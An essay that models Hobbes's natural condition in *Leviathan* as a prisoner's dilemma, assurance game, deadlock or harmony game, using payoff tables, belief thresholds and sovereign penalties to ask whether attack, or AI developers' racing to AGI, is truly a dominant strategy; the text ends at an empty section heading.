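# Hobbes's Natural Condition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Whether Racing Is a Dominant Strategy for AI Developers

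## Hobbes's natural condition and the games used to model it

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) asked what life would be like without government, a situation he called the natural condition of mankind and later writers call the state of nature. He concluded that there would be war, even among people who mostly want to be left alone. From the 1960s on, some readers restated his argument in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) traces this work from John Rawls and David Gauthier, who treated the natural condition as a prisoner's dilemma, to later writers who rejected that model. In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking is each player's best choice whatever the other does, yet when both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had.

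Some people who want their own country or company to build advanced AI first reason in the same way. If a rival holds back, racing wins a commanding lead, and if the rival races, holding back means defeat. So each should race, although everyone would be safer if all held back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma and argue against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) On the view they oppose, an actor would most like to race alone, then for both to hold back, then for both to race, and would least like to hold back while the other races.

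Both arguments depend on which outcome comes first in that list. A man who would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him has a reason to attack even when he is certain that the neighbour will do nothing. If he prefers peace, only the fear of being attacked gives him a reason to attack, and it may be possible to calm that fear. The same is true of a company deciding whether to slow down. The question is whether Hobbes's people, or the companies and states that build AI, actually prefer attacking or racing against a restrained rival to mutual restraint, or whether the people who draw up the table only assume that they do.

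### Chapter 13 of *Leviathan*

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but not by enough to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind, and supports this with a joke that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and there is no better sign that a thing has been shared out evenly.

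Hobbes argues that equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Their aim is mostly their own survival, and sometimes only enjoyment. If someone plants, builds and settles on good land, for example, others will probably join forces to take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty too. The invaders then face the same danger from others.

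The result is diffidence, which in Hobbes's English meant distrust of other people. He argues that the most reasonable protection is anticipation: "by force, or wiles, to master the persons of all men he can", until no remaining power is great enough to endanger him. Hobbes thinks self-preservation requires this much. He adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Because of them, even those who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to invade to increase their own power, since they could not survive for long on defence alone. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation.

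These motives lead to general war wherever people live "without a common power to keep them all in awe". But war in Hobbes's sense need not involve much fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War is likewise a "known disposition" to fight, and it lasts as long as nobody has assurance to the contrary. Most of the harm comes from the disposition itself, because nobody farms, builds or ships goods when he cannot count on keeping the proceeds, and life becomes "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

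Hobbes reminds readers who doubt this that they arm themselves for journeys, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even inside their own houses, all in a country with laws and officers. He does not believe that the whole world was ever in the natural condition at once, but he finds it in civil war, in what he took to be the life of many native peoples in America, and between kings, who stand like gladiators with "their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another". He thus extends the argument to rival states, which also have no power over them. The misery that single people would suffer does not follow in this case, because kings keep their subjects at work behind the frontier forts.

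Hobbes ends the chapter by explaining how people can leave the natural condition. They want peace because they fear death, desire a comfortable life and hope to earn one by work, and they can use reason to find terms on which they could agree. But Hobbes never ranks peace against a successful attack on someone peaceful. *Leviathan* contains no payoffs, so anyone who turns the chapter into a game has to supply them.

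### Two players, two choices

The simplest such game has two players, each of whom either attacks or shows restraint. That makes four possible outcomes, and game theorists have a letter for what each of them is worth to a given player:

- T, for temptation: the player attacks and the other shows restraint.
- R, for reward: both show restraint.
- P, for punishment: both attack.
- S, for sucker's payoff: the player shows restraint and the other attacks.

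A higher number means only that the player prefers the outcome. That preference can reflect anything the player cares about, including the welfare of others, so the model does not require people to be selfish.

A two-player game simplifies a war of everyone against everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also covers many-player versions, including an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit about disarmament in the natural condition. Everyone gains if everyone disarms, but a single person who keeps his weapons can subjugate the rest, leaving them worse off than in the general war, which is why S ranks lowest.

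Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had tried out a game of this kind on colleagues. In 1950 the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García (2014) reprint his wording in *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If one confesses and the other does not, the one who confesses gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither does, both go free. The prison sentences that most people remember come from later versions.

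Confessing is the attack here, since it harms the partner. Take one prisoner and hold the other's choice fixed:

- The other stays silent. Silence brings 0 and confession brings +1, so confession is better.
- The other confesses. Silence brings −2 and confession brings −1, so confession is better again.

A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a better outcome than any alternative, whatever the others do. Confessing is dominant for both men, so both confess and lose one unit each. They would have lost nothing if both had stayed silent.

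Mutual confession is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing his own choice alone. If one prisoner switched to silence, his penalty would rise from one unit to two. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium because either prisoner could do better by confessing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each prisoner can reach this result knowing only his own payoffs, without guessing what his partner wants or will do. Trust therefore does not help him. Even if he fully believes his partner's promise to stay silent, he still does better by confessing.

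All this assumes one-shot play, in which the players meet only once. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, describes the standard form, where the second player chooses without knowing what the first has chosen. Neither player can respond to the other's move during the game, or punish or reward it in a later round. Flood and Dresher, however, had their two colleagues play a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always attack. The mathematician John Nash replied that such behaviour in a long series does not show that attacking would be irrational in a single game.

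### Four rankings

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the AI race with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Assigning these payoffs to the outcomes in different orders produces four different games. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S):

| | Other shows restraint | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who attacks gets 4 rather than 3 if the other does not attack, and 2 rather than 0 if the other does. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, so each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

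Now exchange T and R, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and attacking alone is worth 3, and leave everything else as it was. This is an assurance game (R > T and P > S, with mutual restraint best for both):

| | Other shows restraint | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Attack | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, attacking no longer dominates. Each player does best to show restraint if the other does, and to attack if the other attacks. This gives two equilibria, and both players prefer the peaceful one. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only if both keep at it, while either can leave and catch a hare alone. War is still possible, but only if a player doubts that the other will show restraint, so a believable promise can help prevent it.

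The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are easy to confuse. *The State of Nature*, a set of lecture notes on Hobbes from Pomona College, explains well how two people who do not want to fight can end up fighting. Each suspects that the other is afraid and knows that surprise favours the attacker, so each has to consider striking first. The notes then illustrate the story with a table in which a player does best by attacking someone who waits. The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which players would attack even without fear. The two people in the story seem much more like players of an assurance game, because they have no wish to attack each other.

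Deadlock (T > P > R > S) comes from the prisoner's dilemma by exchanging R and P:

| | Other shows restraint | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Attacking dominates in this game too, but both players prefer mutual attack to mutual restraint. Two developers with this ranking would race, and neither would gain from an agreement to stop. Anyone who calls the race a tragedy for the racers therefore has to show not only that racing dominates, but also that they would rather all hold back than all race.

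The length of play can determine which of these games the players are in. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a player's own risk of losing what they would have earned from the race. Without that risk, two players who are always unsafe would earn more than two who are always safe, in the ratio 68 to 59. If the risk can rise above about 13 per cent, the safe pair do better over the whole race, even though the unsafe move still has the higher payoff in every round. A claim that racing dominates therefore needs to specify the length of play it covers.

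In harmony, restraint dominates. One way to get there is to take the assurance game and exchange P and S, so that mutual attack becomes the worst outcome of all (R > T > S > P):

| | Other shows restraint | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Attack | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Restraint yields 4 rather than 3 in the left column and 2 rather than 0 in the right. Bruns (2018) describes the same path, from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt and then to a game without conflict, as a series of changes in how people rank the outcomes. Bruns sees a practical use for this, because rules and institutions can change these rankings.

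The two players may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose one has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the other those of the assurance game. The first will attack whatever the second does. If the second knows this, the best reply is to attack too, and both get a payoff of 2, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. One player who prefers attacking alone to mutual restraint is therefore enough to start a war, provided the other knows of that preference. This version requires stronger assumptions than the prisoner's dilemma, because the peaceable player has to know what the other wants and trust the other to act on it.

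### When the size of a payoff matters

Whether a strategy is dominant in a one-shot game depends only on the order of the payoffs. If the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma were 4,000 or 3.01, attacking would still give the higher payoff in both columns. Such payoffs are ordinal, meaning they show which outcome a player prefers but not by how much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order.

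Cardinal payoffs also measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory explains that they can be obtained by offering people gambles over the outcomes and seeing what they will pay for better odds of the ones they like. This information is needed when the best choice depends on what the other player does and nobody can be sure what that will be.

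Let q be the probability that the other player shows restraint. The average gain from attacking, compared with showing restraint, is

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

In a prisoner's dilemma both brackets are positive, so the sum is positive for every value of q. The player can believe anything at all about the other and should still attack. In an assurance game T − R is negative, and restraint pays better on average when

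q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With the numbers in the assurance table, that comes to 2/3. A player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint should do the same, and otherwise should attack. If being attacked while showing restraint means ruin, so that S falls from 0 to −20, the order of the four payoffs is unchanged and it is still an assurance game, but the player now has to be about 96 per cent sure. If S stays at 0 and the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 10, about 22 per cent is enough. The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, so two people who agree on how a player ranks the outcomes can still disagree about whether that player should attack.

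A player who has no idea how likely the other is to show restraint might treat both choices as equally likely. Attacking is then better whenever T + P is greater than R + S, as in the assurance table, where the sums are 5 and 4. Game theorists call mutual attack the risk-dominant equilibrium in such cases, even though both players prefer mutual restraint. A more cautious player might consider only the worst that could happen under each choice. That player will always attack, because restraint risks S, the worst payoff in every assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this rule more sensible in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a rational opponent there is trying to do harm. In an assurance game, the opponent may be happy to see the player do well.

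## Why attacking first is said to dominate in the natural condition

On the prisoner's dilemma reading of Hobbes, a person with no government above him does best to attack even a neighbour he knows will leave him alone. Scholars cite three early sources for this reading: Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), and Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971).

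Rawls makes the comparison in a single sentence while discussing public goods, such as national defence, which protects every citizen equally whether or not he has paid his taxes. Taking what others do as given, each person sees that his own payment will hardly change the result, so he has a reason not to pay. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up worse off. Rawls calls this the problem of isolation, identifies it with the prisoner's dilemma, and names Hobbes's natural condition as "the classical example". In a footnote he explains the game using two prisoners and their prison terms, but he cites no passage of *Leviathan* there to show that Hobbes's people have the same preferences.

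Schaefer and Sohn report that Gauthier's book compares the natural condition to the problem of international disarmament. Two years earlier, in *Morality and Advantage*, Gauthier (1967) had imagined two nations in an arms race, A and B, which both know that a full-scale war would be a disaster for them. They would be safer if both disarmed, so they sign a pact to do so. But A gains only from B's disarmament and loses by its own. A's preferences, from best to worst, are therefore to break the pact while B keeps it, for both to keep it, for both to break it, and to keep it while B breaks it. B has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

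In this example, cheating dominates only when the other side has no chance to respond. If B can detect a violation, B will rearm, and A, expecting this, does better to keep the pact. If B cannot detect it, A's cheating has no effect on what B does, and A gains by cheating whether or not B keeps the pact. Gauthier concludes that prudent nations will "adhere openly and violate secretly". Each would even like its own violations to be detectable, because that would give both a reason to keep the pact.

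### The argument, premise by premise

Michael Taylor, a political theorist, looked for the game in Hobbes's own words. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, searches *Leviathan* for evidence of how Hobbes's people would rank each pair of outcomes. Put together from Taylor and the other commentators, the argument has six premises:

1. Attacking a peaceful neighbour pays more than living at peace with him (T > R).
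2. Being attacked while showing restraint is worse than a war in which both attack (P > S).
3. Peace is better for both than war (R > P).
4. The players are alike.
5. Nobody enforces agreements.
6. The players meet only once.

T > R and P > S together make attack the dominant strategy, and R > P makes the result a dilemma.

Hobbes comes closest to stating P > S outright in chapter 14, where he considers a man who gives up his right to use any means he likes while other men keep theirs. Hobbes writes that the man has no reason to do this, because he would "expose himself to prey". Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, makes the same comparison in modern terms. If both sides stay armed, they live in a nervous balance of terror, but if only one does, it can exploit the other with threats.

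Support for R > P is also easy to find in Hobbes. He says all men agree that peace is good, and chapter 13 is largely a description of what they lose without it. Taylor thinks *Leviathan* leaves no doubt about either of these comparisons.

T > R is much harder to support, because Hobbes never makes the comparison and his readers have to look elsewhere in the book for reasons. One reason is gain, since a man who leaves his neighbour's harvest alone when goods are scarce goes without. The Pomona lecture notes, *The State of Nature*, argue that even fear depends on this motive, because people with nothing to gain from fighting would have little reason to suspect each other of planning to attack.

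But the prisoner's dilemma does not fit every case of scarcity. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that if two people need the same indivisible thing to survive, they have no peaceful outcome to choose, because one wins what the other loses. For the dilemma to apply, peace has to leave both people with something worth having, and each must still prefer to take the other's share.

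Safety is another reason to attack first. A man who has mastered his neighbour no longer has to worry about him and can use the neighbour's strength against others. If the two remain at peace, the neighbour may still attack next year. This motive seems to me to fit Hobbes's account of anticipation best, but it fits poorly with a game played only once, because it depends on what the neighbour might do later.

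A commentator can count future safety as part of T, but that treats the future as already settled by one choice.

The last reason is the desire for standing. Hobbes writes that man "can relish nothing but what is eminent", and Taylor takes him to mean that people care about being ahead of others as well as about what they have. In Taylor's model, a person's utility combines his own payoff, p, with his eminence, which is the amount by which p exceeds the other person's payoff, p′:

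λp + (1 − λ)(p − p′),

where λ is the weight he gives to his own payoff. Taylor uses the formula on a game that is already a prisoner's dilemma, but it can also create one. In the assurance game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 4, attacking alone 3, mutual attack 2 and restraint alone 0. If both players give equal weight to payoff and eminence, these become 2, 3, 1 and −1.5. Attacking alone now comes first, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The same happens whenever eminence has a weight of more than a quarter, unless the players care about nothing else. So people who would prefer peace for what it brings them may still prefer conquest if they care enough about coming out ahead.

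Taylor does not think that Hobbes fully establishes T > R. He finds good evidence that attacking pays if anyone else attacks, but he calls Hobbes's argument for the case in which everyone else is peaceful "not wholly satisfactory". Although that case may seem too rare to matter in a large population, it determines whether peace requires a threat of punishment or only a reason for people to trust each other. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Michael Moehler rejects the prisoner's dilemma because he thinks Hobbes's people lack only that trust.

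Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in ability, which is different from having the same preferences. Taylor takes this equality to mean that no man controls the outcome alone, and notes that a prisoner's dilemma already includes this condition. To give the players the same preferences, Taylor relies on Hobbes's habit of ascribing one nature to all men, although Hobbes also distinguishes those who enjoy conquest from those who would be content within modest bounds.

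The natural condition lacks enforcement by definition, because it is life without a common power. Mintoff adds that people in it cannot bind themselves either. They have no equivalent of the sailors who tied Odysseus to the mast, and they are too equal in strength for one to force another to keep his word.

Hobbes never says that people meet only once. A surprise attack that kills its victim rules out further meetings, but most dealings between neighbours leave both alive to meet again, and Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton model the natural condition as a repeated game.

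### What a penalty changes

Suppose that T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking brings one unit more than waiting whatever the neighbour does, so both attack and each gets 1, when each could have had 2.

Now add a sovereign, Hobbes's name for the person or assembly that holds the common power, who imposes a penalty of 1.5 on anyone who attacks:

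| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| Attack | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Waiting is now better by half a unit in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect. At exactly 1 the players would be indifferent, and below 1 attacking would still dominate. If the sovereign catches only half of all attackers, the penalty has to be more than 2 for waiting to be better on average.

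Hobbes describes almost exactly this condition. The sovereign must hold people to their covenants by the terror of a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant". In the table, that benefit is the one unit by which T exceeds R. Once the penalty works, nobody attacks, so nobody is punished. Rawls similarly expects that in a well-ordered society sanctions would be mild and the authorities might never need to apply them.

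The example is simple because attacking gains the same amount whether the neighbour is peaceful or aggressive. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, attacking gains one unit against a peaceful neighbour and two against an aggressive one. If the sovereign imposes a penalty of 1.5 for attacking, peace becomes the best reply to peace, but attack is still the best reply to attack. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Peace becomes dominant only if the penalty exceeds 2.

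What a sovereign has to do depends on whether the natural condition is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Taylor points out that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the sovereign can't keep the peace just by reassuring people that others won't attack. A player who is sure that his neighbour will wait still does better by attacking, so he must fear punishment himself. In an assurance game, reassurance would be enough.

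Some writers linked to the prisoner's dilemma reading describe the sovereign in the second way. Taylor quotes Barry as saying that "it always pays anyway to keep covenants", provided a person can do so without exposing himself. That puts R above T. Rawls similarly places the sovereign's crucial role in what he calls the assurance problem, where people are willing to do their part as long as others do theirs. He may have in mind citizens with a sense of justice rather than Hobbes's people, but in that case the sovereign he describes does not solve the game he says they are playing.

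### Attacking a neighbour and breaking a covenant

Commentators have found two dilemmas in Hobbes. In chapter 13, a person who has promised nothing must decide whether to attack or wait. In chapter 14, he has made a covenant (a contract in which at least one party promises to do his part later) and must decide whether to keep it when the other party may not.

Suppose one man agrees to hand over a horse today in return for grain in the autumn. Once he has delivered the horse, the second man can send the grain and get 2, or keep both and get 3. If they will never deal again and nobody can punish him, the second man keeps both. The owner of the horse expects this, so he does not deliver it, and both are left with 1. Hobbes likewise concludes that the man who performs first "has no assurance that the other will perform after", and therefore holds that any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant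 void in the natural condition.

But Hobbes disagrees with the model about the second man. If the first has already delivered, Hobbes says it is not against reason for the second to do his part, even without a sovereign. He argues that no one can survive alone in a state of war, and that others would accept a man who cheats those who help him as an ally only by mistake. Taylor recognises that this is hard to reconcile with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the second man should always cheat. He prefers a reading in which people face the same payoffs at any given moment but cooperate because they care about what happens later.

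Most of the commentators have covenants or something close to them in mind. Gauthier asks whether a nation will keep a disarmament pact, and Mintoff asks whether a person will give up his right to use force. Rawls discusses people doing their share in a common scheme, and Barry's remark is about covenants. Taylor also begins with covenants, but he mentions a shorter argument from anticipation, or striking first. Hobbes says that nothing protects a man so reasonably as anticipation. This could mean that a man should strike even if others would not, but Taylor suspects that this is "reading too much into too little".

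*The State of Nature* models the attack itself. Pomona College's *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* (2013), a handout for a seminar on Hobbes, gives separate tables for starting a war, keeping one's side of an exchange and obeying the law. All three tables rank the outcomes in the same order, although the choices are quite different.

Eggers complains that most commentators conflate these problems, and argues that violence is the more important one. Hobbes derives the war of all against all from competition and anticipation, without relying on broken agreements. The distinction also affects the evidence for T > R. Hobbes's remark that people expect to benefit from breaking a covenant is some evidence that cheating is tempting, but it does not show that people would like to attack a peaceful neighbour. Keeping the horse and the grain is much less risky than fighting for them, and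 many people who would cheat in this way would not attack.

### War without malice or mistake

The prisoner's dilemma is appealing partly because it explains war without assuming that people are wicked or stupid. Gauthier's two nations both want to avoid war, understand their situation and reason correctly, yet they still cheat. Eggers notes that game theory requires only that people pursue what they want consistently. Someone moved by hatred can be rational in this sense, and so can someone who only wants to survive. Eggers finds that Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* does not depend on people making mistakes either.

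Students of international relations often value Hobbes for his structural account of human relations. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* describes chapter 13 as one of the first such accounts, in which the lack of a common power matters far more than people's characters. On this account, even a group of ethical people would soon turn into "a gang of brutes".

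The prisoner's dilemma does not support so strong a claim. People who would hate to attack a peaceful neighbour rank the outcomes differently, so they play a different game. Rawls makes the same point about the prisoners. If each knew that the other was a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total welfare, or that the other accepted the principles of justice, both would stay silent and their problem would disappear. Ethical people might still fight out of fear, but that can happen in an assurance game.

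The model also gives a simple argument for government. A penalty for attacking would end the war that the table predicts, and everyone has reason to welcome it because it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2. The model does not show how people who cannot keep covenants could create a sovereign by covenant. Eggers thinks that Hobbes does not need to show this. Hobbes wanted to persuade people who already had a government that it would be irrational to want to live without one, and he conceded that most states began in conquest. The table also does not show how much power the sovereign needs. Hobbes wanted that power to be close to absolute, but the calculation requires only someone able to impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from attacking.

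## Whether Hobbes's people prefer attack to mutual peace

If the natural condition is a prisoner's dilemma, each person would attack a neighbour even if he knew the neighbour would leave him alone. Hobbes says that some people are like this and take "pleasure in contemplating their own power in the acts of conquest". But he mentions them to explain why others, who "otherwise would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", also invade. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called the lovers of conquest dominators and the others moderates. Whether attack is a dominant strategy in the natural condition depends mostly on what the moderates want.

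### What moderates want

The word "otherwise" suggests that moderates would stay at home if nobody threatened them, and that they invade only because they could not survive for long on defence alone. If so, they prefer mutual restraint to a successful attack (R > T). A defender of the prisoner's dilemma reading could reply that a man may be glad of peace but still prefer to take his neighbour's field. Hobbes's contrast between moderates and people who enjoy conquest itself does not rule this out, because a man can want the field without enjoying the fight for it. Even so, it would be odd to describe a man who takes the field whenever he safely can as "at ease within modest bounds".

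Hobbes makes a similar point in chapter 11. He says that people never stop seeking power. Often they want more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, rather than because they "cannot be content with a moderate power".

The first law of nature, in chapter 14, does not settle whether Hobbes's people are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. It requires everyone to seek peace as far as he has hope of getting it, and allows him to use every advantage of war when he has no such hope. This fits an assurance game well, because there the hope that a neighbour will hold back is a reason to hold back too, as it is not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But players of a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual peace to mutual war, so they too have reason to look for a joint way out, such as a sovereign.

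Hobbes comes closer to comparing R with T in chapter 15. He says the laws of nature always oblige a man to want people to keep them, but oblige him to act on them only when he can do so safely. A man who keeps every promise where nobody else does will be ruined. If he has enough security that others will keep the laws towards him and he still breaks them, he "seeketh not peace, but war", which Hobbes thinks will lead to the man's violent death. Such a man can choose between R and T, and Hobbes tells him to choose R. But the security may come from a sovereign, in which case fear of punishment would also explain the advice.

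### The Foole

In the same chapter Hobbes answers the Foole, a character who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that since every man has to look after himself, breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever he gains by it. A player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should reason the same way. In reply, Hobbes considers a man whose partner has already performed. The man can keep his word and get R, or break it and get T, and Hobbes tells him to keep it because a known cheat loses his allies.

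Hobbes also argues that we have to judge a choice by what a person could foresee when he made it. A cheat may prosper because others don't notice or foolishly take him back, but he could not have counted on their mistakes, so his success does not make the choice wise.

An E-International Relations article treats the passage as evidence of "ample opportunities for cooperation" without a sovereign. "Ample" seems too strong, since Hobbes defends performance only by the person who goes second, and a covenant also needs someone to go first. Eggers expects few covenants in the natural condition, because most people would distrust the other party too much to make one or begin performing it.

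Hobbes's reply to the Foole is good evidence that allies do better from mutual peace (R) than from attacking a peaceful ally (T), because an attacker would lose his ally's future help. It is weaker evidence about strangers, because a man who attacks someone in the next valley loses no ally, although he may frighten people who could have become allies.

### Passages that favour the prisoner's dilemma

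Dominators rank T above R by definition, since they would attack a peaceful neighbour for the pleasure of it. Hobbes clearly thinks such people exist.

He also describes competition in terms that seem to cover everyone. In Chapter 11 he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". When people compete for riches, honour or command, a competitor's way to get what he wants "is to kill, subdue, supplant, or repel the other". Schaefer and Sohn take him to mean that power is zero-sum, so one person can gain it only if another loses it. If that is right, even a moderate loses something by leaving his neighbour's power alone.

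Hobbes's advice on anticipation is probably the best evidence for the prisoner's dilemma reading. He tells a man to master everyone he can, and makes no exception for neighbours who seem peaceful. He calls this "no more than his own conservation requireth". A moderate cares about his survival more than almost anything else, so if survival requires mastering peaceful neighbours, he should prefer attacking them to living in peace with them. He would then have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma without any love of conquest.

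Glory provides less support. Hobbes says that every man expects others to value him as highly as he values himself, and will hurt those who show contempt in order to "extort a greater value" from them. Schaefer and Sohn point out that this applies to moderates as well as dominators. But Eggers notes that the passage describes a reaction to an insult rather than a wish to rule others. A man who fights when people insult him may be content with neighbours who respect him.

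Dominators also seem to be only a secondary part of Hobbes's argument in chapter 13. He argues from competition and distrust to anticipation before he mentions them, and then introduces them with "Also", as a further reason to attack. Eggers found that the Latin edition of 1668 drops this word. In that edition, people who would conquer the whole world for glory seem to be the only reason moderates have to invade. Eggers prefers the English because, a few lines earlier in the Latin, Hobbes still says that competition makes enemies of any two people who want the same thing, whether or not either is a dominator.

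In either edition, moderates attack out of fear. Schaefer and Sohn observe that Gauthier and Kavka both recognised that the argument depends little on dominators, yet both modelled it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a dominator's preferences. Gauthier may have changed his mind, since Eggers thinks a 1988 essay by Gauthier favours the assurance game without using the name.

### Assurance and compliance

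*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler 2009) distinguishes two problems that can prevent cooperation. People have a problem of assurance when they are willing to cooperate if others do, but cannot be sure others will. They have a problem of compliance when some of them would break an agreement even if they were sure everyone else would keep it. An assurance game has only the first problem, and a prisoner's dilemma has the second.

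Moehler finds the two problems in two separate laws of nature. The second law is that a man should be willing to give up his right to all things "when others are so too". The only other condition is his own safety, so only doubt about other people stops him. The third law is that people should perform the covenants they have made. Moehler takes the second law to be about leaving the natural condition and the third about life afterwards. He concludes that compliance becomes a problem "only after society is established".

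That is where Moehler places the Foole. He supposes that the Foole gets 6 from cheating if nobody finds out, and −2 if the sovereign catches her and takes her life. If the chance of being caught is 3/8, cheating is worth

(5/8 × 6) + (3/8 × −2) = 3

on average. Keeping faith with others who do the same is worth 4, so she should keep faith. Any chance of detection above 1/4 would be enough. Punishment has thus turned the Foole's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Moehler argues that the sovereign must never let a detected Foole off, and should exclude or even kill her. Game theorists call this a grim strategy, because one violation ends cooperation for good.

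So Moehler accepts that some people prefer T to R until a sovereign threatens them, but he excludes them from the natural condition proper and puts them in an "extended state of nature". Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes puts dominators in chapter 13, where they give everyone else another reason to attack. They also see no reason why the second and third laws could not both address problems people face before there is a sovereign. This seems right, since Hobbes discusses at length whether covenants hold in the natural condition. The second law is still good evidence that many people there lack only assurance, but it does not show that everyone does.

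### How sure a person has to be

Two farmers live in neighbouring valleys with no government above them. Both are moderates, and each must decide whether to stay at home or raid the other. Moehler's payoffs for the assurance game are R = 4, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −2, so raiding a peaceful neighbour (T) is worth less than mutual peace (R), even though it brings in his harvest. One possible reason comes from Kavka, whom Moehler cites. An aggressor exposes himself to his victims' defensive violence and shows everyone that he is dangerous, so others may decide to get rid of him first.

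Let q be the probability that the neighbour stays at home. Staying at home is then worth 4q − 2(1 − q) on average, and raiding is worth 3q.

| Chance that the neighbour stays at home | Value of staying at home | Value of raiding |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 66.7 per cent | 2 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1.5 |

The farmer should stay at home if he is more than two-thirds sure that his neighbour will too. The earlier formula for the threshold, (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], gives the same answer. P − S is what the farmer loses by staying at home when his neighbour raids, which is 2 here, and R − T is what he loses by raiding when his neighbour stays at home, which is 1. Because the first loss is twice the second, he should stay at home only if peace is more than twice as likely as a raid.

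Maximin is game theorists' name for the cautious rule described earlier, which picks the choice with the best worst case. Here it picks raiding, because the farmer's worst payoff is 0 if he raids and −2 if he stays at home. It does so even though raiding is not dominant, since a farmer who knew that his neighbour would stay at home would do better to stay at home too. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) makes the general point that a player in an assurance game has a reason to cooperate, because that may bring the best outcome, and a reason not to, because it may bring the worst.

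Eggers thinks that moderates will use maximin, because they fear death above all and nobody in the natural condition knows what to expect from anyone else. They will therefore attack "as if" attack were dominant. But a moderate who strictly follows maximin ignores everything he learns about his neighbour, unless it rules out an attack altogether. This does not fit the first law of nature very well, because Hobbes makes the duty to seek peace depend on how much hope of it there is. The belief threshold fits better, because under it a moderate should attack when he has little hope of peace, as under maximin, but seek peace when he has enough.

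Hobbes's sentence on anticipation could mean that attack is dominant, that it has the better expected outcome given what people believe, or that it has the better worst case. He writes that "there is no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", but he says this follows "from this diffidence", and a dominant strategy would be best even without distrust. He also recommends anticipation as a way for a man to "secure himself", which is narrower than saying that attack is best for everything the man cares about. And he has the man master others only until no other power is great enough to endanger him, whereas someone who simply preferred conquest to peace would have no reason to stop there.

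So in this sentence Hobbes claims that attack is the best protection for people who distrust each other. He doesn't say there whether they should attack because a raid is likely or because a raid would be so terrible that even a small chance of one is too much. This matters little in practice if the distrust is permanent, since moderates would then attack as reliably as dominators.

### The peaceful equilibrium

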